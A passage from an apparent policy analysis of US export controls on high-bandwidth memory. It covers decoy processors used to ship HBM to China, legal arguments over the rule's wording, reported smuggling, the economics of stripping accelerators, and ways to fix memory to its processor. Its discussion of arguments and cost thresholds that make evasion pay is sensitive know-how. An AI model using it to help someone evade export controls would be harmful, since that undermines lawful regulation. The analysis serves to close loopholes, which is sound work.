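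The eight stacks can supply about 9,400 GB/s, but at two operations per one-byte weight, this processor could use at most 500 GB/s. About 95% of the memory's bandwidth would go unused, so the design would make little sense for a buyer who intended to use the accelerator.

#### A stack whose base die does some computing

Customized base dies make the boundary between memory and processor less clear. If a designer moves the memory controller from the accelerator into the base die, the base die is still a control interface and the stack remains under 3A090.c.

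If the base die also performs, say, 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second on data before sending it to the main processor, it is less clear that the sentence on permanence applies. It might, because BIS did not write that the logic chip may serve *only* as an interface. Even if it doesn't, memory is probably still the dominant function, since the customer buys the stack mainly to store data and feed another processor, so 3A090.c probably still applies.

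An exporter could dispute this, because BIS gives "in-memory processors" as an example of processors under 3A090. As a processor, the stack would have a TPP of only 400, a quarter of the lowest threshold, and would not need a license under the control list. Oddly, adding a modest amount of computing to a stack could thus free it from a control that would otherwise apply. More exporters may be tempted to make this argument as custom base dies become common.

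### Does the decoy already break the rule?

Getting a package through customs does not make it legal, but press coverage of the reported smuggling has tended to treat decoys as lawful. Tom's Hardware, for instance, called them "legal exports" in its headline.

The best argument that the decoy is illegal rests on the word "dominant", which requires comparing the processor with the memory. If the processor can use only a twentieth of the memory's bandwidth, and the buyer plans to throw the processor away, the exporter is mainly selling memory.

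BIS's reason for the exclusion supports the same conclusion. The agency left accelerators out of the HBM control because it thought the controls on the finished product would be enough. No such controls apply to a processor with a TPP of 8, so an exporter who relies on the exclusion for one benefits from it where BIS's reason does not hold.

A less convincing argument is that such a weak processor is only a control interface, so the sentence on permanence covers it. BIS wrote about a chip "designed as" an interface, but a smuggler can commission a chip that runs programs, however slowly.

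The exporter can respond that the note concerns what the chip does, and that even a slow chip does processing. The note doesn't mention the buyer's plans. Within the package, the memory serves the processor, just as it does in an H20. The H20 was already on sale when BIS wrote the rule, so the agency knew that companies were combining limited computing power with a lot of fast memory. It could have set a minimum ratio between the two but didn't.

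Fair notice is also an issue, because a company should be able to tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. BIS defined TPP and performance density in detail, including which operations count, but gave exporters no way to calculate a dominant function. Criminal penalties under US export law also require a willful violation. The exporter could add that BIS stated without qualification that controls on the finished product were sufficient. In License Exception HBM, BIS even provided for Chinese designers to receive memory in packages below the processor thresholds, though only if the memory was old.

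The case for illegality is stronger for a crude decoy, because fair notice is a poor defense for someone who knows that the processor will be thrown away. But the case weakens quickly with even modest improvements to the processor. To use the full 9,400 GB/s of the eight stacks for a single user, a processor needs about 19 trillion operations per second, which is a TPP of around 150. The lowest threshold is 1,600. A chip between those two figures could generate text at an impressive speed and have a plausible commercial use, so it would be very difficult to call it a memory product, even if it cost little enough to discard.

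The smuggler may be breaking the law at other points anyway. If the company that orders the packages has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, a supplier who knows this needs a license to deliver the bare stacks to a packaging plant in South Korea. Once a workshop in Shenzhen has removed the memory, each loose HBM3E stack has a density of 9.7 again. On a straightforward reading, selling it to a Chinese chip maker is a transfer within China that also needs a license. US regulations forbid exporters to proceed with a sale if they know a violation will follow, so an exporter who knew the plan could be liable even if the package had been classified correctly.

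Both routes depend on proving what someone knew. A packaging plant that takes an order from a design firm registered in South Korea may not know who owns the firm. BIS also has little power over a workshop in Shenzhen.

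## Is exported memory being removed and reused?

Exported memory is probably being removed and reused, but nobody has shown publicly how much. The evidence comes mainly from two investigations, by the research firm SemiAnalysis in 2025 and by The Information in November 2026. Both describe traders who export memory with a decoy processor. Neither seems to have documented a working accelerator that contains a recovered memory stack.

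### The 2025 allegation

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese firm that designs chips for other companies. They said Faraday then had the packaging company SPIL mount the memory beside a cheap logic die and sent the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory.

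Their main evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose steeply from the start of 2025, just after the HBM controls took effect. The timing is suspicious, because a Chinese buyer had no reason to pay for an unwanted processor while it could still buy bare stacks legally. But a distributor's revenue doesn't show what its customers did with the goods. Some of the rise could also be sales from the December 2024 rush that CoAsia booked late.

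The analysts had less support for the claim that the memory came off easily. They wrote only that they "think" the packages used very weak solder with a low melting point.

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025) reports that the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese business newspaper, also called it unrealistic for Huawei to reuse desoldered HBM, especially given the very high speeds that AI processors require.

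Wang had an obvious interest in calling this impossible, which is a strong claim. If he was thinking of an ordinary accelerator package, he and SemiAnalysis could both be right about the engineering, since SemiAnalysis was describing packages built to be taken apart. The Commercial Times' point about speed is harder to dismiss, because a stack might survive removal but not run reliably at full speed. Neither side appears to have published a test of a recovered stack, the obvious way to settle the question.

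China had just stockpiled millions of stacks of HBM2E by early 2025, so it also seems a little odd that buyers would go to this trouble for more, though perhaps they expected to need it.

By September, SemiAnalysis believed the flow had stopped. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that the companies' revenue had returned to normal, which they attributed to their own disclosures, first privately in late January and later publicly. The fall in revenue is some evidence that the trade was illicit, because sellers of illicit goods tend to stop when exposed, but it would fit equally well with a large legitimate order that had ended. The analysts warned that other HBM smuggling might continue, though in February 2026 AI Frontiers still described this breach as apparently contained.

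SemiAnalysis also changed its description of the exported chips, from a cheap logic die in April to "non-functional chips" in September. The difference matters legally because a chip that does not work can hardly have processing as its dominant function.

### The November 2026 account

Reporters from The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know Huawei's supply chain, according to Stan. One smuggler is a man in his forties who speaks Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. His chip design firm makes decoy processors, which give it a reason to order top-grade HBM in volume.

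Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach the memory to these decoy processors. The packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors, and couriers and daily commuters carry them to the mainland in luggage and car trunks. Many stacks crack or warp when the workshops in Shenzhen remove them. The workshops sell the undamaged ones mostly to Huawei's customers.

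The Shenzhen broker who quoted about $4,000 for an HBM3E unit, presumably one stack, said the price had been several hundred dollars a year earlier. Comments from Reuters' sources about unofficial prices give some support to the figure, but not to the method.

It is strange that couriers carry the packages across the mainland border in luggage. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the packages are legal exports, the couriers aren't evading any American rule there. They may be avoiding Chinese taxes and customs records, or the smugglers may be less sure than some journalists that decoys are legal.

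#### What the account lacks

The Information said that the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. TechRadar noted that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Without volumes, nobody can tell whether the workshops supply a few hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand. The lack of a failure rate also makes it hard to estimate how much memory leaves the factories for each stack that reaches a buyer.

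The sources also have a stake in what they report. A broker, for example, can earn more if buyers believe memory is scarce and $4,000 is the going rate. Still, it would be surprising if smugglers and customers had all invented the same elaborate scheme, especially one so close to what SemiAnalysis had described.

Wide coverage can make the story look better confirmed than it is. Tom's Hardware, TechRadar and several Korean newspapers all summarized The Information's report, and Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified it. The only support that is even partly independent is the SemiAnalysis allegation, which concerned an older type of memory and, as far as anyone has shown, different companies.

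*韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026), a report in the South Korean business daily Herald Business, quotes a smuggler who orders memory from South Korea. He said that several other traders now use his route, which, if true, means the trade involves more than one firm. He also said that regulators can catch the traders more easily as their number grows. He expects tighter enforcement and plans to sell most of his stake in his company next year.

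However, an obscure design firm seems unlikely to obtain large quantities of HBM3E during a worldwide shortage, because Samsung and SK Hynix have far better customers waiting. A small firm might buy through a distributor or take stock that the big accelerator makers don't want, but either would limit how much it could get.

#### Replies from companies and governments

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since US restrictions began in 2020. These replies are compatible with the smugglers' account, because a memory maker can follow the rules without knowing where its customers' packages end up.

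Both companies have good reason to find out whether exported memory is being removed and reused. 서 cites the case of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip foundry. After its chips turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, the US government investigated TSMC and ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China.

By early December 2026, neither BIS nor the South Korean government appeared to have responded publicly to the report. In the US House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar praised the November rule on remote access for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", but that rule does not address packaged memory. The lack of a response is weak evidence either way, since investigators seldom announce a case while they are working on it.

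### Stockpiling, smuggling and recovery

Korean memory can get into a Chinese accelerator in three ways, and news reports often run them together:

- **Stockpiling:** Chinese companies bought bare stacks before the controls took effect.
- **Smuggling of bare stacks:** traders ship loose memory to China in breach of the controls.
- **Memory recovery:** traders export memory inside a package, and someone in China removes it.

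Permanently affixing HBM would hinder only its removal from exported chips for reuse. If most of Huawei's foreign memory came from stockpiling or from smuggled bare stacks, this would have made little difference to the company so far.

Patel and colleagues put Samsung's direct share of the stockpile at 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks. They explain that Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei.

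Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million of the 13 million stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs. The estimate assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, with 16 GB in each, and that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging. It subtracts the memory used in the roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei had already made. Patel and colleagues had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025.

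Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 910Cs for 2026 includes 150,000 added for memory smuggled in 2025, which let Huawei save part of its stockpile. At eight stacks each, those accelerators need 1.2 million stacks, or 1.5 million counting packaging losses. So even if every stack smuggled in 2025 had come out of a decoy package, recovery would have supplied only about a tenth as much memory as stockpiling.

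### Why the Ascend 910C teardown cannot settle it

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, examined several samples of the 910C. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), the firm found processor dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM. The samples contained parts from both Samsung and SK Hynix.

The teardown is good evidence that Huawei used Korean memory, but it can't show how Huawei got it. A Samsung stack is the same product whether Huawei bought it through a middleman in November 2024, a courier carried it over the border loose, or a workshop removed it from a decoy. The type of memory doesn't identify the source either, because the stockpile was largely HBM2E and SemiAnalysis said CoAsia was also shipping HBM2E to Faraday. Given the quantities, most of the memory in 910Cs probably came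 from the stockpile.

A memory maker's assurance that it has stopped selling to a customer doesn't prove that its memory no longer reaches that customer. SK Hynix may well have sold nothing to Huawei since 2020, but its memory still ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

A closer examination might narrow down where a stack came from. A manufacturing date in 2025 or later would rule out the stockpile, although it wouldn't distinguish a smuggled bare stack from a recovered one. Signs that the stack had been attached twice would point to recovery, but the workshop might have removed them. The best evidence would probably come from the memory makers. HBM stacks carry an electronic serial number, so Samsung or SK Hynix could in principle look up who first bought a stack. If the buyer was a design firm with no real customers, that would leave little doubt about the stack's origin.

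Huawei's newer chips will be better evidence than the 910C on whether exported memory is being reused, because any Korean HBM3E in them could not have come from a stockpile of HBM2E. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the 960 generation in 2027, and a teardown could then test the claim.

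### How much memory might be involved

Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled HBM will supply 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 depends on the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday. The calculation works like this:

1. Take the monthly revenue that each company reports, and treat anything above its normal level as sales of smuggled HBM.
2. Divide by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to get a quantity of memory.
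3. Assume that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei and that it is HBM3 or HBM3E, which the 950DT can use.
4. Convert the memory into accelerators with 96 GB each.

The 96 GB version of the 950DT has four stacks of 24 GB, so 80,000 accelerators contain 320,000 stacks. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory would cost about $115 million, not counting packaging losses or the fifth that goes to other companies.

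Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. That caution is justified, because nearly every step could be wrong by a lot. Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, which raises a distributor's revenue even if it sells no more memory, and the method would count that increase as smuggling. If CoAsia sells memory to Faraday and the model adds the two companies' extra revenue together, it may also count some memory twice.

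The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which is close to the "several hundred dollars" the Shenzhen broker remembered from a year ago but less than a tenth of the current Shenzhen price. Distributors presumably receive much less than a broker charges at the end of the chain. If they received even $30 per gigabyte, though, the same revenue would represent half as much memory, and the estimate would fall to 40,000 accelerators.

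SemiAnalysis had also alleged a trade in HBM2E, which does not fit the 950DT, but believed that the trade had ended by September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 can therefore be right only if these companies resumed smuggling or never stopped, and also moved to newer memory. Its published explanation does not mention an allowance for stacks that break during removal. If half broke, obtaining 320,000 usable stacks would require 640,000 in exported packages.

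Most of these corrections would lower the estimate. The main reason it might be too low is that the method covers only two companies, and the smugglers who spoke to The Information may buy from others.

In Epoch AI's scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply of HBM. That is far more than ten times today's smuggling, because the estimated smuggling in 2026 equals about a third of the Chinese HBM that goes into 950DTs, and the domestic supply will have grown a great deal by 2028.

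At $15 per gigabyte, the scenario requires over $40 billion worth of memory, a flow that Epoch AI itself calls implausibly large. That is about 2.7 billion gigabytes, or 111 million 24 GB stacks, more than eight times the stockpile from before the controls. To reach even 11% of Nvidia's output this way, Huawei would also need enough processor dies and packaging capacity to use all the memory.

Smaller flows could still matter within China. If Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are right, smuggled memory increases Huawei's supply of 950DTs by a third.

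### When dismantling pays

Whether anyone would take an accelerator apart for its memory depends mainly on what the accelerator would sell for in one piece. Dismantling pays if

number of stacks × price per working stack × recovery rate > price of the whole accelerator + cost of the work

Dividing the right-hand side by the value of all the stacks gives the recovery rate at which the owner breaks even. If this rate is over 100%, the owner loses money even if every stack survives.

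An H200 has six stacks of memory, worth $24,000 at $4,000 each. AsiaOne's figure of over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s comes to more than $100,000 per accelerator, at about seven yuan to the dollar. Part of that pays for the rest of the server, but even if the H200 accounted for only half, it would be worth about twice as much as its memory. A workshop that recovered 50% of the stacks would get $12,000 for them, when it could have sold the intact accelerator for several times more.

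Nvidia's B300 comes closer to breaking even. Its eight stacks would sell for $32,000, and Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for the whole accelerator. The Chinese black-market price would probably be much higher. Even at $40,000, the owner would need to sell each stack for $5,000 to break even if every stack were recovered, or for $10,000 if only half were.

The table compares these accelerators with two other sources of memory. It leaves out the cost of the work. The prices of the broken H200 and the decoy are illustrative assumptions, and the decoy's price is what it costs the smuggler to make and deliver it.

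| Source of memory | Stacks | Value of stacks at $4,000 each | Price or cost of the whole | Break-even recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working H200 | 6 | $24,000 | $107,000 | 446% |
| Working B300 | 8 | $32,000 | $40,000 | 125% |
| H200 with a dead processor | 6 | $24,000 | $5,000 | 21% |
| Decoy package | 8 | $32,000 | $6,000 | 19% |

#### Working accelerators

A memory shortage doesn't necessarily make working accelerators worth stripping for their memory, because it tends to raise the price of accelerators too. Over the year to October 2026, the price of an H200 server in China roughly tripled, while the broker's price for HBM3E rose about eightfold, if "several hundred dollars" means $500. The memory in an H200 went from about 8% of the accelerator's price to about 22%. The price of a stack would still have to rise roughly another ninefold for a workshop to break even if it paid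 the full server price and recovered half the stacks.

Dismantling the H20 comes closer to being profitable, because its processor is so much weaker. At a recovery rate of 50%, its six stacks would bring in $12,000, so dismantling would be worthwhile only if a working H20 sold for less than that. The $12,000 is probably an overestimate, since the H20 carries HBM3, which likely sells for less than HBM3E.

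Removing the memory could make more sense for an owner who could neither use nor resell an accelerator. For example, if China banned the use of Nvidia chips and owners could not sell their accelerators abroad, the memory could be the most valuable thing they had left.

#### Broken cards

An accelerator with a dead processor and good memory is a much better candidate for memory salvage. A buyer who paid $5,000 for one would make a profit if two of its six stacks survived.

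Broken cards could keep a workshop in business, but they could hardly supply a chip maker because there are few of them. If China had 100,000 accelerators with six memory stacks each, 5% failed every year, and the processor was to blame in half of these cases, those with failed processors would provide 15,000 stacks a year. At a recovery rate of 50%, 7,500 would be usable, compared with 320,000 in Epoch AI's scenario for 2026. Some failures also come from the memory, and a repair shop may prefer to fix a broken card and sell it whole.

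#### Decoys

The maker of a decoy doesn't sacrifice a useful accelerator, but must still pay for the memory, processor, packaging and couriers. The $6,000 cost in the table allows $500 for each stack and $2,000 for everything else. At a 50% recovery rate, the smuggler would receive $16,000 per package, a profit of $10,000. This helps explain why smugglers would tolerate frequent breakage.

The result is fairly robust to higher memory prices. At $1,500 per stack, the package would cost $14,000 and the smuggler would break even at a recovery rate of 44%. Unlike broken cards, decoys can also supply many stacks of the same type.

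A year ago the same business would have made little financial sense. If a stack of HBM3E cost $360 and sold for $500 in China, a smuggler would have needed to recover 72% of the stacks to cover the cost of the memory, before paying for the processor or the packaging. The Information wrote that the method had recently begun to catch on, which fits the rise in price. A large trade in decoys in early 2025 is harder to explain at these prices, unless the packages were as easy to take apart as SemiAnalysis supposed or HBM2E was selling at a better margin.

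Four stacks for a 950DT would cost $16,000 at the Shenzhen price, while Epoch AI assumes that the finished accelerator sells for about $20,000. Buyers who buy their own memory at that price must therefore want the accelerator very badly or be paying well above Epoch AI's assumed price for it.

If more Chinese HBM lowered the price to $1,000 a stack, smugglers would have to recover 75% of the stacks intact to break even on the $6,000 decoy. Most would probably give up at that price if breakage is as common as The Information's sources describe.

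## How firmly memory can be fixed to a processor

Whether stripping a package is profitable depends on the recovery rate, which depends partly on how the maker attached the memory. HBM is permanently affixed, in the engineering sense, if nobody can recover it in working order at a worthwhile cost. Permanence is therefore a matter of degree, because better equipment or higher memory prices can make recovery profitable.

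The table lists six ways to fix memory in place. They are not a strict ranking, and a maker can combine several of them.

| Attachment | Effect of removal on the stack | Extra cost to the maker | Status for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder alone | Heat damage, but many stacks may survive | None | Suspected in decoys |
| Solder and resin | Cracks, warping, torn contacts | None, since packages need resin anyway | Normal in accelerators |
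| Tamper-evident | As above, with traces left behind | Small | Idea |
| Tamper-responding | Disables the stack, if the designer arranged for that | High | Idea, though security devices use it |
| Metal to metal, without solder | Serious damage or destruction | High, mainly in lost packages | In development, but only inside the stack |
| Electronic pairing | No damage, but the stack won't work elsewhere | Design work and key handling | Idea, with related research |

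### Solder

Thousands of microbumps, tiny metal posts tipped with solder, connect a stack to the interposer. They have typically been about 40 micrometers (0.04 millimeters) apart. Micron's HBM3E in Nvidia's B300 has contacts of this kind, according to TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*. Solder joints are reversible because solder melts when reheated.

Solder also holds the layers of the stack together, so a workshop that heats the joints under the stack to loosen them also heats the joints inside it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, each DRAM die is only 30 to 50 micrometers thick, which is thinner than most human hairs. Patel and colleagues note that such thin dies are prone to warping and breaking even in the factories that make them.

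A stack can survive losing a contact or two, because the HBM2 standard from JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, includes commands for remapping faulty data lanes.

Normal accelerators do not rely on solder alone, because their materials expand at different rates when hot, and repeated heating would eventually crack the joints. A decoy only has to hold together during shipping, so SemiAnalysis's guess about weak solder was at least plausible.

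### Solder and resin

After soldering, the packaging plant fills the gap under the parts with underfill, usually an epoxy resin, which hardens when heated. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, underfill spreads the stress of uneven expansion over the whole component and bonds the component mechanically to the surface below.

The same article calls removing underfilled parts "extremely difficult". The resin softens and swells before the solder melts, and the pressure then forces solder out of neighboring joints. Prying the part loose can tear off contact pads.

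These warnings come from circuit-board repair, where repairers want to save the board and usually throw the part away. A smuggler's workshop in Shenzhen wants only the part, so much of the damage that repairers complain about doesn't matter to it. The damage that matters is to the stack itself, including joints that still conduct but will soon fail.

Because of that last risk, Microchip, an American chip maker, tells customers not to reuse a wafer-level package, a chip with almost no casing, in a finished product after removing it from a board. But that advice reflects a manufacturer's standard of reliability, and a buyer who can't get HBM any other way might accept memory that fails after a year.

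A maker could try a tougher resin to discourage removal, but the resin also affects how long the accelerator lasts. One chosen mainly to prevent removal could make the accelerator less reliable for every buyer. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package* reports tests on a package 72 millimeters square in which the choice of underfill and lid adhesive was critical for controlling warping and resisting mechanical stress.

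### Tamper evidence

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define a tamper-evident measure as one that lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. They suggest makers might mount components in a way that shows if someone has taken them apart and put them back together.

Electrical measurements could also reveal tampering. Nearly any probing, polishing or scratching of a chiplet (a small die designed to share a package with others) changes the impedance of its power supply network, according to research described in *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023).

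Evidence of tampering deters only people who fear being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification that separates attackers who want to avoid discovery from "openly adversarial" ones, who don't mind it. A workshop that sells loose memory stacks and discards the processors belongs in the second group. An inspector would also hardly need a seal to notice that an H200's memory was missing.

Tamper evidence might be more useful later, when investigators examine a Chinese accelerator to find out where its memory came from. If removal changes a stack's electrical properties in a recognizable way, investigators could tell whether the stack was taken from another processor or smuggled bare. Nobody appears to have tried this with HBM.

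### Tamper response

A tamper-responding device acts when it detects interference. For example, some hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys for banks and other companies, already erase their keys if opened.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI accelerators. A sealed enclosure would hold the chip and all its memory. If someone breached the enclosure, the system would wipe its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it.

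Neither response would deter someone who only wanted the memory. DRAM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a loose stack holds no secret to erase, and the workshop was going to throw the processor away. To prevent reuse, the response would have to disable the stacks. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to disable a chip, such as blowing fuses, deleting the calibration values that its input and output circuits need, or physically destroying the silicon. A designer might apply these methods to the base die of each stack.

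The protection must also work while the accelerator is unplugged, such as in a courier's luggage. One option is to power it with a battery. Another is to derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure destroys the key even without power. The second option works only if the memory requires the key to run, which ordinary HBM does not.

Accelerators are hard to seal because they draw hundreds of watts and must shed the heat. False alarms are another concern. If one accelerator in a thousand had a false alarm each year, and the response destroyed its memory, a data center with 100,000 accelerators would lose about two a week, with little left to repair. O'Gara and colleagues point out that existing anti-tamper methods have barely been tested on high-performance AI chips. This lack of testing also matters for location checks that depend on protected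 keys.

### Metal to metal, without solder

Hybrid bonding joins two very flat surfaces directly, copper to copper and insulator to insulator. The parts stick on contact, and heating them later makes the bond permanent. After that, nobody can separate them without damaging components, according to *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* by Adeia, which develops the technology. Adeia says a factory can remove a faulty die only in an early period before the heating.

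Hybrid bonding comes closest to the everyday meaning of "permanent", and it is on the memory makers' roadmaps. The industry expected to need it for HBM4, because removing the solder bumps would let 16 layers fit within the 720-micrometer height limit. JEDEC then raised the limit to 775 micrometers, which left room for the bumps. Semiconductor Engineering expects widespread use only with HBM5, around the end of the decade, although Patel and colleagues observe that the technology always seems to be one generation away.

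Its arrival would not by itself make HBM harder to remove. Those plans concern the joints between layers inside the stack, but a workshop needs to break the joint between the stack and the interposer. If that joint is still solder, the stack will come off much as before, and it might survive removal better because it would contain less solder to disturb.

To make the attachment permanent, a maker would have to hybrid-bond the finished HBM stack to the interposer or directly to the processor. No accelerator on the market appears to be built this way.

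The main drawback would be lost packages. Small failure rates add up across stacks, as they do inside a single stack. If each of eight stacks bonds successfully 99% of the time, about 8% of packages are scrapped, along with their processors and all their good memory, unless the factory catches the fault early. The surfaces must also be almost perfectly clean. Memory makers want to test every die before they stack it, but the test probes can scratch the pads and leave particles. Chiu, Guo and colleagues at Micron describe combining tested dies with hybrid bonding as a great challenge.

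### Electronic pairing

Electronic pairing leaves the memory physically removable but makes it useless with any other processor. O'Gara and colleagues propose this in general terms as "component pairing", in which parts compare identifiers and won't work in a new combination. For HBM, it could go like this:

1. The memory maker stores a secret key in the base die, different for each stack, where outside circuits can't read it.
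2. Once the package is complete, the plant pairs the stack with its processor. Each stores what it needs to verify the other, and the base die blows a fuse so that nobody can repeat this step.
3. Whenever the accelerator starts, the processor sends the base die a random number, called a challenge. The base die combines the number with its key and returns the result for the processor to check.
4. The base die sends the processor a challenge in return.
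5. If the processor's answer is wrong or missing, the base die keeps the path to the DRAM closed.

The challenge is different each time, so a recording of an earlier exchange is useless.

The fourth step is essential for preventing reuse, because the memory's base die has to check the processor. Phone makers already use pairing in the other direction, where the phone checks whether a replacement screen or battery is the original. If only the processor checked the memory, recovered memory would still work in a Huawei accelerator, because Huawei would have no reason to include the check.

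A check made only at startup could be bypassed, since a different processor might take over after the original had passed. A stronger design would authenticate the traffic continuously, though it would run somewhat slower and use somewhat more power.

Nobody appears to have built electronic pairing for HBM. The closest precedent is InvisiMem, a research design that *SecDDR* (2022) describes. It creates a mutually authenticated channel between a processor and the logic layer of the Hybrid Memory Cube, an older kind of stacked memory. Every data packet carries a code that lets the receiver confirm the packet is genuine and current. InvisiMem's designers considered the wiring between the logic layer and the DRAM impractical to attack because it runs through the silicon of the stack, which is a good argument for putting the lock in the base die.

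InvisiMem, however, was designed to protect an owner's data from outsiders. Pairing has to protect the memory from its owner, who can take it to a laboratory and has plenty of other stacks to practice on. *SecDDR*'s own design avoids mutual authentication to keep the memory simple and fast, and leaves all the checking to the processor. That suits data protection but would not stop reuse.

#### What the JEDEC standards provide

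Ordinary HBM already has some of the necessary features. Under JEDEC's HBM2 standard, every stack must return a unique 82-bit identification code on request. Each stack must also use fuses to permanently repair faulty memory cells, so it can record something irreversibly.

The memory stack's test port has room for 256 commands. The standard defines 20, none of which exchanges cryptographic keys, and leaves 128 for memory makers to define, which is ample space for a command that pairs the stack with one processor. The stack's identification code can't pair them on its own, because the stack returns the same code to any processor that reads it.

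JEDEC's standards also encourage interchangeability, which makes recovered memory worth having. JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. It allows a single memory controller to work with both HBM3 and HBM4, although the two may need different interposers, according to I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations*. HBM4 adds a safety feature against row hammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory cells, but this feature does not affect which processor may use the stack.

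#### Do custom base dies make pairing feasible?

Custom base dies probably remove the main technical obstacle to pairing memory with a processor. Pairing needs a protected key, a source of random numbers, a small cryptographic circuit and a way to block the data path. Since HBM4, some memory makers have built their base dies with the 12- and 4-nanometer processes normally used for logic, according to an analyst quoted in 郑's *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM* (2026). These processes leave much more room for added functions.

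Nvidia is going further with NVHBM, a custom base die announced in August 2026. Nvidia moves the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, from the processor into the base die and uses a narrower connection of its own design. The first named customer is Amazon's chip division, for its Trainium4 accelerator, according to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), and Nvidia plans to use NVHBM in its future GPUs. 郑 cites reports that Nvidia has asked Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to use 3-nanometer base dies from TSMC, and that Samsung has agreed. Samsung declined to comment.

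NVHBM would make reuse harder even without a lock. A Chinese designer who recovered an NVHBM stack would need a processor with Nvidia's proprietary interface, which has no public standard to build from. Nvidia has commercial reasons to use the design, which offers more bandwidth and leaves more room on the processor die, so this obstacle may appear whatever governments do.

But incompatibility is weaker than pairing. A designer who obtained the specifications could build a matching connection that would work with every NVHBM stack. A stack could also move legitimately between any processors that use the connection. Nvidia plans to sell the technology to many companies, which would increase the supply of compatible processors. Its description of NVHBM doesn't mention authentication.

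#### Research on authenticating chiplets

Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of checking that the chiplets in a package are genuine. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) checks each chiplet's signature without exposing it to the other vendors. It uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads authentication over several chiplets so that the package needs no central security component.

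*InterPUF* (2026) puts the check in the interposer. It uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose behavior depends on small manufacturing variations and so serves as a fingerprint. This is appealing for HBM because a stack moved to another package would sit on an interposer with a different fingerprint. So far the design exists only as code and simulations.

All three proposals are meant to detect untrustworthy parts, such as cloned or substituted chiplets, in an otherwise trustworthy package. Smuggled HBM is genuine and would pass these checks. A designer might adapt the same methods so that the stack checks the package, but this research does not show that this would work at HBM's speed and cost, or against an owner determined to break it.

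### A measurable meaning of "cannot be removed"

Faraday's president said that recovering HBM by desoldering was impossible, and smugglers say that workshops do it all the time. A testable definition would help settle such disagreements. One possibility is this:

> HBM is permanently affixed if a skilled team that has practiced on identical packages and spends up to $3,000 per stack recovers no more than 10% of the stacks in working order.

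"Working order" should mean that the stack runs at its rated speed in a new package and passes the memory maker's usual reliability tests. Otherwise a laboratory might count stacks that start up once and fail a week later. The practice matters because a workshop improves over time.

The two numbers come from the economics of recovery:

cost per working stack = (price paid per stack + cost of removal) ÷ recovery rate

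A decoy that costs $6,000 and carries eight stacks costs the smuggler $750 per stack. If half the stacks are recovered in working order, each working stack costs $1,500 before labor. At a 10% recovery rate, each costs $7,500, well above the Shenzhen price of $4,000. Even with perfect recovery, the smuggler would lose money by spending more than $3,250 to remove each stack, so a budget of $3,000 per stack covers nearly every removal method that could be profitable.

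The 10% ceiling isn't strict enough for scrap. A workshop that bought a dead accelerator with six stacks for $600 and spent $100 removing each one would pay $2,000 per working stack even at a 10% recovery rate. A regulator concerned about scrap would need a lower ceiling and would have to revise it whenever memory prices changed a lot.

#### Applied to solder and resin

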